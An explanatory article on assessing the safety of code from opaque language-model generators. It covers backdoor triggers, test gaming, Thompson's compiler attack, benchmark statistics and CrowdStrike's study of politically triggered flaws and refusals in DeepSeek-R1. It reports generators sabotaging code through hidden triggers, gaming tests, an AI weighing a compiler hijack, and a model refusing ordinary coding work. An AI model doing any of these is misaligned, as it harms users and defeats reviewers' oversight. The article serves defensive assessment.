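# How to establish that an opaque AI system is safe before it writes code for production

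## What is being asked, and why can the generator not just be inspected?

Large language models are neural networks that produce text, including program code. In a few years they have gone from finishing single lines for a human programmer to drafting whole features. A model that writes code, alone or inside a larger system, is a code *generator*. Before its code goes into *production*, where software serves real users or controls real equipment, somebody has to decide whether the code is safe to run. Unsafe code could, for example, leak customers' records or open a valve at the wrong moment.

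Inspectors of most engineered things can start from the design, but a generator has no design in that sense. It is *opaque*, meaning that nobody understands its internals well enough to predict what it will do. Opacity is a matter of degree, and researchers understand some of what happens inside these networks, but nobody understands a whole network.

### How a language model comes to write code

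A language model takes a sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, such as a word, a bracket or part of a variable name) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the model repeats the computation. The model is a function $p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns its input into probabilities.

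The weights start out random. In pre-training, an algorithm processes a vast body of text, much of it public code, and slightly adjusts the weights to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. Fine-tuning repeats this on examples of requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts (for code, often by running tests), and the algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Google's flagship model of October 2026 went through the same stages. For programming work, developers usually put the model inside an agent, a loop that lets it open files, run commands, read the results and try again.

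Nobody writes down how the model should decide. In an ordinary banking program, a line of code refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance, and a reviewer can find that line and ask its author about it. The equivalent in a neural network is a pattern across a great many numbers with no names or comments, and researchers have to work out what it does by experiment.

Exhaustive testing cannot replace inspection, because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible requests 1,000 tokens long is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros. In a 2023 post, *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse gives the example of a model that offers medical advice. Training and adversarial testing can make its developers fairly sure that it will not recommend homeopathy. They can hardly become *very* sure, since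 they cannot try every input or follow what all the model's arrays of numbers are doing.

### From a suggestion to a change in production

An agent asked to fix a bug typically edits several files, runs the project's tests and submits the result as a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine. The submission triggers an automatic build, more tests and a scan for security weaknesses, as Kumari describes in *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity*. A person, another AI system or both may comment. Then somebody merges the change into the main code, and a later release carries it into production. Any program or person that accepts or rejects the generator's output during this process is a *checker*. The amount of checking done by people varies. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes some agents that merge code with step-by-step human review and others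 that do so nearly autonomously.

AI already writes a large volume of production code. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses how far AI has automated the laboratory's own research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), from the Russian outlet iXBT, AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. Engineers handed 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. About 88% of changes still needed a human edit, and a person checked every change before release. Across GitHub, the largest host of program code, agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*.

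Human reviewers have struggled to keep up with code written by AI agents. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports on a study of more than 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After agents arrived, the average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for more work nearly doubled. Any plan that relies on people reading everything the generator writes has to account for both increases.

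### Trusting the producer and checking the product

Skalse's post begins by comparing a mathematician's proof with a chess player's move. Others can check the proof line by line, and its correctness does not depend on who wrote it or why. To accept that the chess move is right, however, they must either trust the player's skill and willingness to give good advice, or play well enough to judge the move themselves.

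Skalse likens the difference to a boundary in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Problems in the class NP may be very hard to solve, but each solution has a short *certificate*, a record that lets a small checker confirm the answer quickly. For example, finding the prime factors of a huge number is hard, but proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying them. Nobody knows of such a shortcut for the hardest problems in the larger class EXP, such as chess extended to boards of any size. Confirming that a chess move is best means looking at the opponent's replies, then at the answers to those replies, and so on.

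Anyone can confirm in seconds that a program gives the right answer on one input. It is much harder to confirm that the program keeps unauthorized users out on *every* input, unless it comes with a proof.

If nobody can check what a network produces, people have to base their trust on the network itself, by studying its internals or testing it adversarially, or on the training process that made it. Skalse suggested another route, in which the opaque model writes a transparent AI system and people rely on that system instead. If an uninterpretable AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work) has to write that system, a reader of the post asked, "how do we first check if this AGI is safe?"

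Skalse replies that, in theory, nobody needs to know whether the writer is safe if they can verify what it wrote, just as with the mathematician. In practice, Skalse adds, the writer must be "reasonably aligned", or close enough to its users' intentions. At minimum, people must be able to get it to write the code without hiding backdoors they cannot detect.

The second part is a large concession, because it leaves the reader's question open for every flaw that the available checks would miss. Suppose one change in a hundred contains a dangerous flaw and the checks catch 95% of such flaws. Then one change in 2,000 carries a dangerous flaw into production. But this calculation assumes that where flaws occur is unrelated to what the checks cover. If the generator places its flaws in areas the checks do not cover, a catch rate measured on accidental flaws is meaningless. A *sound* checker gives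 a stronger guarantee because it never accepts a false claim, though it may reject true ones. If a sound checker covers the property that matters, the generator's character is irrelevant to that property, and what Skalse says holds "in theory" also holds in practice.

Skalse also expected the remaining requirement on the generator to be much easier to meet than full alignment of an autonomous agent. He argued that writing software is "myopic", meaning that a system can do it without lasting goals of its own, so the generator can be more of a tool than the software it writes. This argument was more persuasive in 2023 than it is now. The Japanese outlet @IT reported in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* that GitHub's annual survey for 2026 found a steep rise in activity around June, which coincided with the spread of agents that track their own progress over several days and direct other,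 specialised agents. Working on a task for days does not prove that a system has lasting goals, but it makes the system harder to compare to a simple tool.

### Four ways generated code can be unsafe

"Safe" covers several concerns, and evidence that resolves one may be useless for another. For example, a company might ask a generator for a small function that returns an invoice when a customer enters its number.

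The simplest failure is an honest error, such as a function that works except for invoices dated 29 February. Ordinary tests, code review and records of past failures can all provide evidence of such errors, because nothing steers them away from the places where people look. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has cited a one-third drop in code rollbacks as a sign that AI is helping people write better code (Hindustan Times, *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*). In a rollback, developers restore an older version after a bug or other problem. The drop is decent evidence about honest errors, though rollbacks reflect only problems that somebody noticed.

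An insecure habit is harder to see. In this case, the function pastes whatever the customer typed straight into a database query. Every ordinary customer gets the right invoice, so functional tests will pass, but an intruder who types a fragment of query language instead of a number can read the whole table. The generator has reproduced a pattern that is common in the code it learned from. Because the habit recurs, researchers can measure it by giving the generator many security-sensitive tasks and counting how often the weakness appears. Scanners can also search the finished code for the known pattern.

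In *test gaming*, the generator passes a check without doing the task it is meant to test. Suppose the company's tests request three particular invoices, and the function returns stored copies of those three. Passing these tests is then no evidence that the function works, however often they are run. Tests that the generator has never had access to will expose the trick, and so will a reader who compares the code with the request. If a shortcut earned a high score during reinforcement learning, training made that shortcut more likely, and Mowshowitz considers vulnerable training environments the easiest way to reinforce bad behaviour. Google DeepMind assesses "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" separately.

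Skalse's reply concerned deliberate sabotage. In this case, the function works correctly and securely, except that it hands over any invoice when the request contains one particular string. The string is a *trigger*, and the hidden behaviour it sets off is a *backdoor*. An attacker might have tampered with the training data, or the generator might have acquired aims that its developers never intended. Random tests would almost certainly miss a trigger of, say, sixteen lower-case letters and digits, because there are about 8 × 10^24 such strings. A proof that covers all inputs, close reading of the code, or a limit on what the running program can reach does help against sabotage, and evidence from the generator's internals and training may help too. A good test record is weaker evidence here than in the other three cases, because a saboteur would want one.

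The four have different causes, but the code itself may not reveal the cause. A saboteur could deliberately copy the insecure habit of using pasted queries so that the sabotage looks like carelessness. An advantage of checking the code is that a checker that rules out pasted queries does so whatever the motive, while a statistic about how often the generator makes mistakes depends on the assumption that they were accidental.

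### Thompson's compiler

Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it famous in his Turing Award lecture, though Karger and Schell had published the idea in 1974, as Wheeler (2005) notes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Thompson discussed the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary instructions that a machine runs. The C compiler was itself written in C, so an older compiler had to translate each new version.

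*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless consequence of this loop. Suppose a programmer wants the compiler to accept the symbol `\v` for a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. The programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it once and installs the result. The programmer can then change the source to define `\v` as `\v`, and it will still compile correctly. The number is now only in the binary, not in the source that people read.

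A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, the result accepted both the correct password and another that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. This works because a program can print its own text along with any other text it carries. He could then compile once, install the result as the official compiler and delete every trace from the source. The source code of both programs was then clean, but each newly compiled login program still had the backdoor. According to Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried the attack on a real victim, who never noticed. Even examining the binaries did not help, because the compiler had also rigged the tool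 that displays them.

"You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. Taken literally, the advice is useless because nobody builds a computer system alone. The narrower lesson concerns the *trusted base*, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself check. A reviewer who approves source code relies on a compiler and hardware that the review did not check. This is also true for AI-written code, and there the agent may have access to the build tools. Mowshowitz quotes Gemini 4 Argon on a "compiler hijack", which the model rejected because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. The decision was right but the reason was poor, since it offers little assurance about jobs that no researcher will write up.

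### Wheeler's remedy, and why it fails for a language model

David A. Wheeler found a defense against Thompson's attack, which most specialists had for two decades thought had no answer. He calls it diverse double-compiling. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s its published source, and T a second compiler of unrelated origin. In the simplest case, where A was produced by compiling s with A itself, the method works as follows.

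1. Compile s with T, and call the resulting compiler X.
2. Compile s again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X will differ from A, because T produces different machine instructions. But if A is faithful to its source, s, then X and A behave alike and must compile s into the same binary, so Y should match A exactly. If A contains Thompson's alterations, the two will not match, because Y was produced by way of T and lacks them. To escape detection, an attacker would also have to corrupt T in a way that takes effect during this procedure, but the defender can choose T after the attack. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)* supports the method with a formal proof and trials on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that had been deliberately corrupted.

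A match shows that the source accurately describes the compiler's binary, so people can go back to reviewing source. It does not show that the compiler is harmless. Wheeler's example of what the method would typically miss is a 2016 version of Microsoft's Visual Studio, which quietly inserted usage-reporting calls into the programs it compiled.

Wheeler's test can't be applied to a language model, because there is no source code s. The nearest equivalent is the training program, the training data and the random choices made during training. One could in principle use these to train the model again and compare the weights, but training on thousands of chips rarely repeats bit for bit and would be enormously expensive. Even a perfect match would establish only that these weights came from those data. Wheeler's test is useful because the reviewer can read the source code to learn what the compiler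 does. Trillions of words of training data would give a reviewer little more insight into what the model will do.

Comparing the programs that two language models write for the same request does not show that either model is safe. The programs will differ, and both may be correct, so a difference in the code does not show that either is wrong. Running them side by side shows whether they behave the same way, but only on the inputs somebody thinks to try. The models have also learned from much of the same public code, so they may share flaws. If both learned to paste a customer's text into a database query, their two invoice functions will agree, and both will let an intruder in.

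## How much can testing the generator show?

Since nobody can read a generator's design, testers give it many programming tasks, judge each program it writes and count the unsafe ones. A fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of judging the answers is a *benchmark*. Benchmarks are good at measuring common security flaws, which current models produce often. It is harder to use them to show that a dangerous failure is rare enough to accept, mostly because confirming a very low failure rate takes a very large number of tests.

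### From a task to a verdict

*BAXBENCH* (Vero et al., 2025) introduced a design that several later benchmarks build on. It has 28 scenarios, each describing the server side of a small web application. The model has to build each application in 14 programming frameworks, which makes 392 tasks.

For something like the invoice service, testers would give the model a description in English and a formal list of the requests the service must answer. The model writes the whole application, and the testers run it in an isolated container. They send ordinary requests to see whether it works, then hostile ones. One attack might put a fragment of database code where the invoice number belongs (*SQL injection*). Another might ask for a file outside the permitted folder, where the testers have planted a random string. If the application returns that string, the testers have proof that it is vulnerable.

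The important score is the share of tasks in which the program passes every functional test and survives every attack. A security score alone is useless, as Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, because a program that does nothing passes every security test.

Writing a fair security test takes care. Wu and colleagues started from 150 real vulnerabilities with known fixes, and required each test to fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the fixed code. They also pasted the lines of the fix into the vulnerable program as comments, which have no effect when it runs, and rejected any test that then passed. They did this because many of the older tests they began with searched the source text instead of running the program, so a solution could sometimes pass just by adding the right comment.

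### Scanners and attacks

Researchers have to write separate attacks for every scenario, so many studies use *static analysis*, in which a tool searches source code for weaknesses without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes a range of tools. Semgrep matches code against written rules, while CodeQL can follow data from where a user enters it to where the program uses it. The same rules work on any program, so scanning takes little work.

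Static analyzers are less accurate than their overall pass rates suggest. For *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), trained reviewers checked 1,080 programs by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for the flaw that each task was designed to provoke. They judged 61% secure. Semgrep passed 60%, but its verdicts matched the reviewers' on only 65% of the individual programs. CodeQL passed 80% and matched on 61%, no better than calling every program secure. Of the programs the reviewers judged vulnerable, Semgrep caught 54% and CodeQL 34%.

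In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) tested 654 Python programs in which neither Semgrep nor another scanner, Bandit, had found anything. A language model looked for likely flaws, wrote attacks and ran them. It confirmed or partly confirmed a vulnerability in 95 of the programs (14.5%). The programs came from collections of risky and deliberately vulnerable code, so ordinary code that passes a scanner should have fewer vulnerabilities. But the model ran attacks only where it already suspected a flaw, so it may have missed others.

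A successful attack is very strong evidence of a security hole. A failed attack shows only that this attack failed, so scores from attacks are upper limits on security, sometimes well above the true level. In *AutoBaxBuilder*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) had language models write new attacks for BaxBench's scenarios. These flagged more than twice as many solutions as the experts' attacks had. The team audited all 71 new attacks by hand and found one unsound. But the new set missed 164 insecure solutions that the experts' set had caught, mostly because it did not check for passwords stored as plain text.

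### Recent scores

Wu and colleagues published the least favorable recent results in October 2026. They turned each of their 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks of increasing size: fill in a missing function, write a missing file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. None of the 450 requests mentioned security. The six agents they tested produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5, the best on security, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1% of tasks. For 252 of the tasks, no agent produced code that was both.

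Von Arx and colleagues had found a similar gap in earlier models. They used their automated method to create 40 new scenarios, again in 14 frameworks each. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best. Its programs were correct in 83% of cases and both correct and secure in 36%. On the ten hardest scenarios, the share that was both fell to 25%.

Wu and colleagues' scores estimate what happens when a programming task contains a security trap and nobody mentions it. Every task in their set comes from a place where a real project had a security flaw, and for most of the set they deliberately favoured the harder cases. Much everyday programming involves no such trap, so the scores don't show that three-quarters of AI-written code in production is dangerous.

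The most prominent industry figures come from Veracode, which sells code scanning and so has a commercial interest in the findings. For its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, Veracode tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. In each task, the model completed one function from a comment, and Veracode's own scanner judged the result, so the method has the weaknesses of static analysis. The average pass rate was 56%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 68%.

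The tasks also cover only four types of flaw. Veracode reports pass rates of 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, but only 15% for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in another user's web page, and 12% for log injection, where an attacker forges entries in a program's records. The average therefore depends heavily on which flaws the testers chose, and dropping the two worst types would raise it to 85%. The four rates average 49%, not the headline 56%. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes equal numbers of tasks for each type, so the headline figure must use some other weighting or set of models.

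### Do better programmers write safer code?

Veracode's figures suggest that general progress in coding doesn't bring security with it, so low scores may not be temporary. Since 2023 the share of generated code with valid syntax has risen from about 50% to 95%, while the share that passes the security scan has stayed between 45% and 55%. In the 2026 report, models specialised for code averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Models that reason before answering did slightly better, at 56%. But valid syntax is only a basic part of programming skill, and nearly every model fails on two types of flaw, which lowers the average.

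Wu and colleagues also found that a model that completes more tasks does not always write secure code more often. Kimi-K3 completed about nine tasks in ten but had the lowest rate of code that was both working and secure, 16.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed only 73.6% of tasks but wrote secure code slightly more often.

Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on the other side in *SoK*, a survey with its own experiments. They wrote 6,382 quiz questions about the rules of secure coding and tested ten models. Models that scored higher on the quiz tended to write more code that was both working and secure on a benchmark of 119 short tasks (the rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means identical rankings). General ability may explain some of this correlation, since a more able model will do better on the quiz and also write more working code. In any case, lack of knowledge is not the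 main problem. The four systems the researchers studied most closely averaged at least 86% on every part of the quiz and still wrote a good deal of exploitable code.

The type of flaw explains part of this. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the agents avoided memory errors in 34% of attempts but avoided leaking private information in under 1%. A careful programmer routinely checks the length of a list, and a better model will too. But deciding which customer details a reply may contain requires a policy, which the request never stated.

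The results also depend partly on how the request is worded. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for secure code, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. Two other models gained 15 to 17 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained one. So the better models can write safer code than they do by default, though GPT-5.6 Sol still failed on more than half of the tasks with the reminder.

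### What a clean record proves

Suppose that models improve until a tester finds no unsafe programs at all. How low must the failure rate be?

Let $p$ be the chance that a task produces an unsafe program. If the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

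The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

If a generator completes 3,000 test tasks without writing an unsafe program, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate might be zero, but a generator that fails on one task in a thousand would still pass all 3,000 about one time in twenty. If a company gave that generator 100,000 tasks a day, it would write about 100 unsafe programs a day.

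| Clean tasks in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Unsafe programs a day at that limit, with 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 3,700 |
| 450 | 0.66% | 660 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every ten days |

The top two rows use the task counts of Veracode's test and Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Even with a perfect score on either, the generator could still produce hundreds or thousands of unsafe programs a day at this volume. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

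The formula also assumes that the tests recognise every unsafe program. If they catch only a share $d$ of them, the limit becomes about $3/(dn)$. If they catch half, for example, 3,000 clean results support a limit of 0.2%. The real share may be lower, since BaxBench's expert-written attacks caught fewer than half of the insecure solutions if the automated attacks by von Arx and colleagues identified those solutions correctly.

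### The limits for life-critical software

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems whose probability of failure must be no higher than $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ on a mission of one to ten hours. The rule of three applies to hours as well as tasks, so showing a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or more than 300,000 years. Running many copies at once does not help enough. In the paper's example, a system with a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure on a ten-hour mission would run an average of $10^{10}$ hours before failing, so even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take about 114 years on average to appear.

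Butler and Finelli also examined attempts to extrapolate from small samples. A *reliability growth model* fits a curve to a program's failure rate as programmers find and fix its bugs, then extends the curve to predict the rate after later fixes. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bugs. They extended this trend to the level a flight system would need. Programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and waiting for the last one to cause a failure would alone take about 340,000 years. This calculation generously assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

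Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem through probabilities of future success. Suppose that before testing a person considers every failure rate $\lambda$ equally likely, which is known as a uniform prior. After $t$ hours without failure, Bayes' rule gives $\lambda$ the probability density $te^{-\lambda t}$. The chance of another $s$ clean hours is then

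$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}.$$

If $s$ equals $t$, the chance is one half, so 1,000 hours without failure give only even odds of another 1,000. Being 95% confident in the next 1,000 hours would take 19,000 hours without failure. By the equivalent calculation for separate tasks, after 3,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 100,000 are all clean is about 3%.

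One can object to the uniform prior because it treats very high failure rates as just as likely as low ones. Someone with good reasons to expect reliable software will get better odds, but much of the confidence then comes from those reasons, which need evidence of their own. Littlewood concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

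A code generator is in some ways an easier case than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testing can establish very low failure rates for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can be tested quickly. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the test in their million-year example would take 16 days. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a generator in parallel, so even 3 million tasks may be feasible. Judging the results is harder. Von Arx and colleagues cut the human work on a new scenario from three hours to 15 minutes, at a cost of about $4 for the models. At that rate, 3,000 scenarios would cost about $12,000 and take 750 hours of checking, while 3 million would take 750,000 hours.

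A tester who can see the model's next-token probabilities can extrapolate in another way. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a line of code gives the chance that the model will write that line at that point in the program, even if it never does so during the test. The tester could calculate the chance of one particular unsafe database query in each of 3,000 tasks, see how the largest values grow as the sample grows, and extend the pattern to 3 million tasks. This uses far more information than a count of zero failures but, as with the growth models, the pattern may not continue. The tester also has to specify the unsafe code in advance, and there are countless ways to write an unsafe program.

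### When the numbers stop applying

All of these calculations depend on independent trials, test tasks that resemble the real ones, and a generator that stays the same, none of which is safe to assume in practice.

Wu and colleagues' 450 tasks include each vulnerability three times, so they are not 450 independent trials. If an agent's three attempts always succeeded or failed together, the benchmark would provide only as much evidence as 150 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate after a perfect score would be 2% instead of 0.66%. Attempts sometimes differ, so the true limit would lie between these figures. Running the same request a thousand times also shows little about other requests.

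In production, too, one failure can make others more likely, because an agent may copy an insecure function that somebody has already accepted into the project. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. The tasks in each pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained a safety check. Without the check, the share of secure results fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five agents. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

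The same experiment shows why test tasks and instructions need to be realistic. A company with an old, careless code base can't rely on an agent's score from tidy projects. When Sun and colleagues told the agents to follow the project's existing style, as many companies would, the gap widened for all five and reached 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A general reminder about security narrowed the gap, but GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% in secure surroundings and 68% in insecure ones. Even a realistic sample of ordinary tasks won't test how an agent responds to a secret trigger.

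Benchmarks become less realistic once they are public. A model may have seen the tasks or their solutions in training, which is called *leakage*, and then its score partly measures memory. Leakage can raise scores, but it can also lower them. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the original vulnerability. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source in half of its attempts, and failed only because the testers had cut off network access. Newly written scenarios, like those of von Arx and colleagues, avoid the problem until they enter the training data. A company can also write private tasks based on its own work, and these have the further advantage of resembling the tasks the generator will get.

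The most awkward assumption is that the generator stays the same. Developers replace models every few months, and users change the instructions and agent software around them even more often. Each change can alter the failure rate. When Patir and colleagues added a request for secure code to 119 short tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini went from failing the security test to passing it on 20 tasks, but from passing to failing on six. The request helped overall but still invalidated some earlier passes. Giving the same model a file system and a command line raised its rate of programs that were both working and secure from 60.5% to 91.6%, so the bare model's score would have been a poor guide to the agent's performance.

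Strictly, then, $n$ goes back to zero after every change. Earlier test results make it more plausible that a slightly altered model will behave well, but nobody can tell from the weights how much an alteration will affect its behavior. To keep its evidence valid, a company has to fix the version of the model, the standing instructions and the agent software, and test again before deploying a change to any of them. Each time, it needs another 3,000 clean tasks to restore a limit of 0.1%.

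## Can a generator pass its tests and still write unsafe code later?

It can, if the unsafe behaviour depends on something that the tests rarely contain. Suppose a generator writes insecure code only when its prompt includes a certain phrase, and that phrase occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million. The chance that at least one of 100,000 randomly chosen test prompts includes it is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%.$$

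There is a more than 90% chance that the testers never see the behaviour. By the 3/n rule, they would need 3 million tests for a 95% chance of encountering the phrase even once. Even then, they might not notice anything unusual, because current generators write insecure programs so often that one more would look like an ordinary mistake.

The calculation applies to a phrase that turns up by accident. Random tests are even less useful against a planted trigger, because an attacker can make it so obscure that no one else would type it.

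Some triggers are neither secret nor planted. They are ordinary details of a prompt that nobody thought to vary.

### A detail that should not matter

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the best-known search for such details. CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. The researchers ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or web service could not affect the results.

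The test used 50 programming tasks in ten security categories, such as database access and cryptography. A standing instruction described the model as a code-generating assistant and usually added whom the code was for, such as "for a financial institution" or "run by Uyghurs". Each model did every task five times under each of 121 versions of this instruction, including one with no addition, and so produced 30,250 responses. The additions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the security of the code.

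A second language model judged every response on a scale from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person rated 85 randomly chosen responses on the same scale. In 91% of cases, the judge was right about whether the code was vulnerable.

CrowdStrike found severe vulnerabilities in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses when nothing was added to the instruction. The share was 27.2% when the instruction included the detail that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code after mentions of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, but it did not publish those rates.

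DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. Sometimes it planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning and then refused in its final answer. Since no outside filter was running, training must have produced the refusals. Compared with the vulnerability rates, the refusals are stronger evidence that political content can change how this model handles a purely technical request.

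In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community group. The result looked finished, with a sign-up form and a panel for managing accounts, but it never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Every repetition had severe flaws, though CrowdStrike does not say how many there were. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

### How much of the rise is real?

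Each setting had 250 responses, so 19% is about 48 vulnerable programs and 27.2% is 68. If both settings had the same true rate, a gap at least this wide would appear about 3% of the time. That would be respectable evidence if CrowdStrike had planned this one comparison in advance. But there were 120 settings to compare with the baseline, and about six of them would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/120, or about 0.0004. The Tibet result falls far short of that. To have an 80% chance of confirming a rise of this size under the correction, CrowdStrike would have needed roughly 1,000 responses per setting. (All this treats the responses as independent, although five come from each task.)

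In the Lawfare article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected CrowdStrike of selecting its worst results. CrowdStrike gave a rate for one very specific setting, but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong, or Tibet without the industrial control system. The complaint is fair, and the missing rates could resolve much of the uncertainty. CrowdStrike's list of phrases fits a design in which each place or group appeared in 12 settings, or 3,000 responses. With samples that large, even a difference of three percentage points would be distinguishable from chance. CrowdStrike may have based its statement that the effects were significant on such pooled figures, but outsiders cannot check.

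The published comparison also changes two things at once, the industrial control system and Tibet. In earlier figures from the same research, which Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* quotes from the Washington Post, 22.8% of answers were flawed for industrial control systems with no place named. If CrowdStrike measured both figures in the same way, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 points, and a gap of 4.4 points between two sets of 250 is well within chance. Tom's Hardware reported a rate of 42.1% when the code was for the Islamic State, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But governments nearly everywhere regard the Islamic State as an enemy, so the largest effect in the study is weak evidence of a bias specific to Chinese politics.

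The judge's 9% error rate is also about as large as the effect. Although errors spread equally across settings would only obscure a real difference, the judge could create a false one if its errors depended on the setting, for instance if it was stricter about code for industrial equipment. Eighty-five ratings are too few to rule this out across 121 settings.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause could be *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. Training that taught the model to associate "Falun Gong" with bad things might have made its work generally worse whenever the name came up. Experts cited in Slashdot's extract offered other possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage on government orders and poorer training examples from regions like Tibet.

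Another possible explanation is that irrelevant details in a prompt often make generated code a little worse. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) analyses more than 35,000 solutions to technical tasks. Describing the user's demographic background lowered functional correctness by an average of 1.54 percentage points, in both proprietary and open-weight models. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that vulnerabilities become more common as requests become less clear, complete and consistent, even without malicious intent. A fair test of the political explanation would compare Tibet with a politically neutral place. CrowdStrike's settings included "based in the USA", but the company published no rate for that setting either.

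Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) comes closest to a replication, using newer models tested in May 2026. For one task, the researchers asked each model for an administration console, once in neutral terms and once on behalf of a US government agency. With the agency request, the vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, the only American model.

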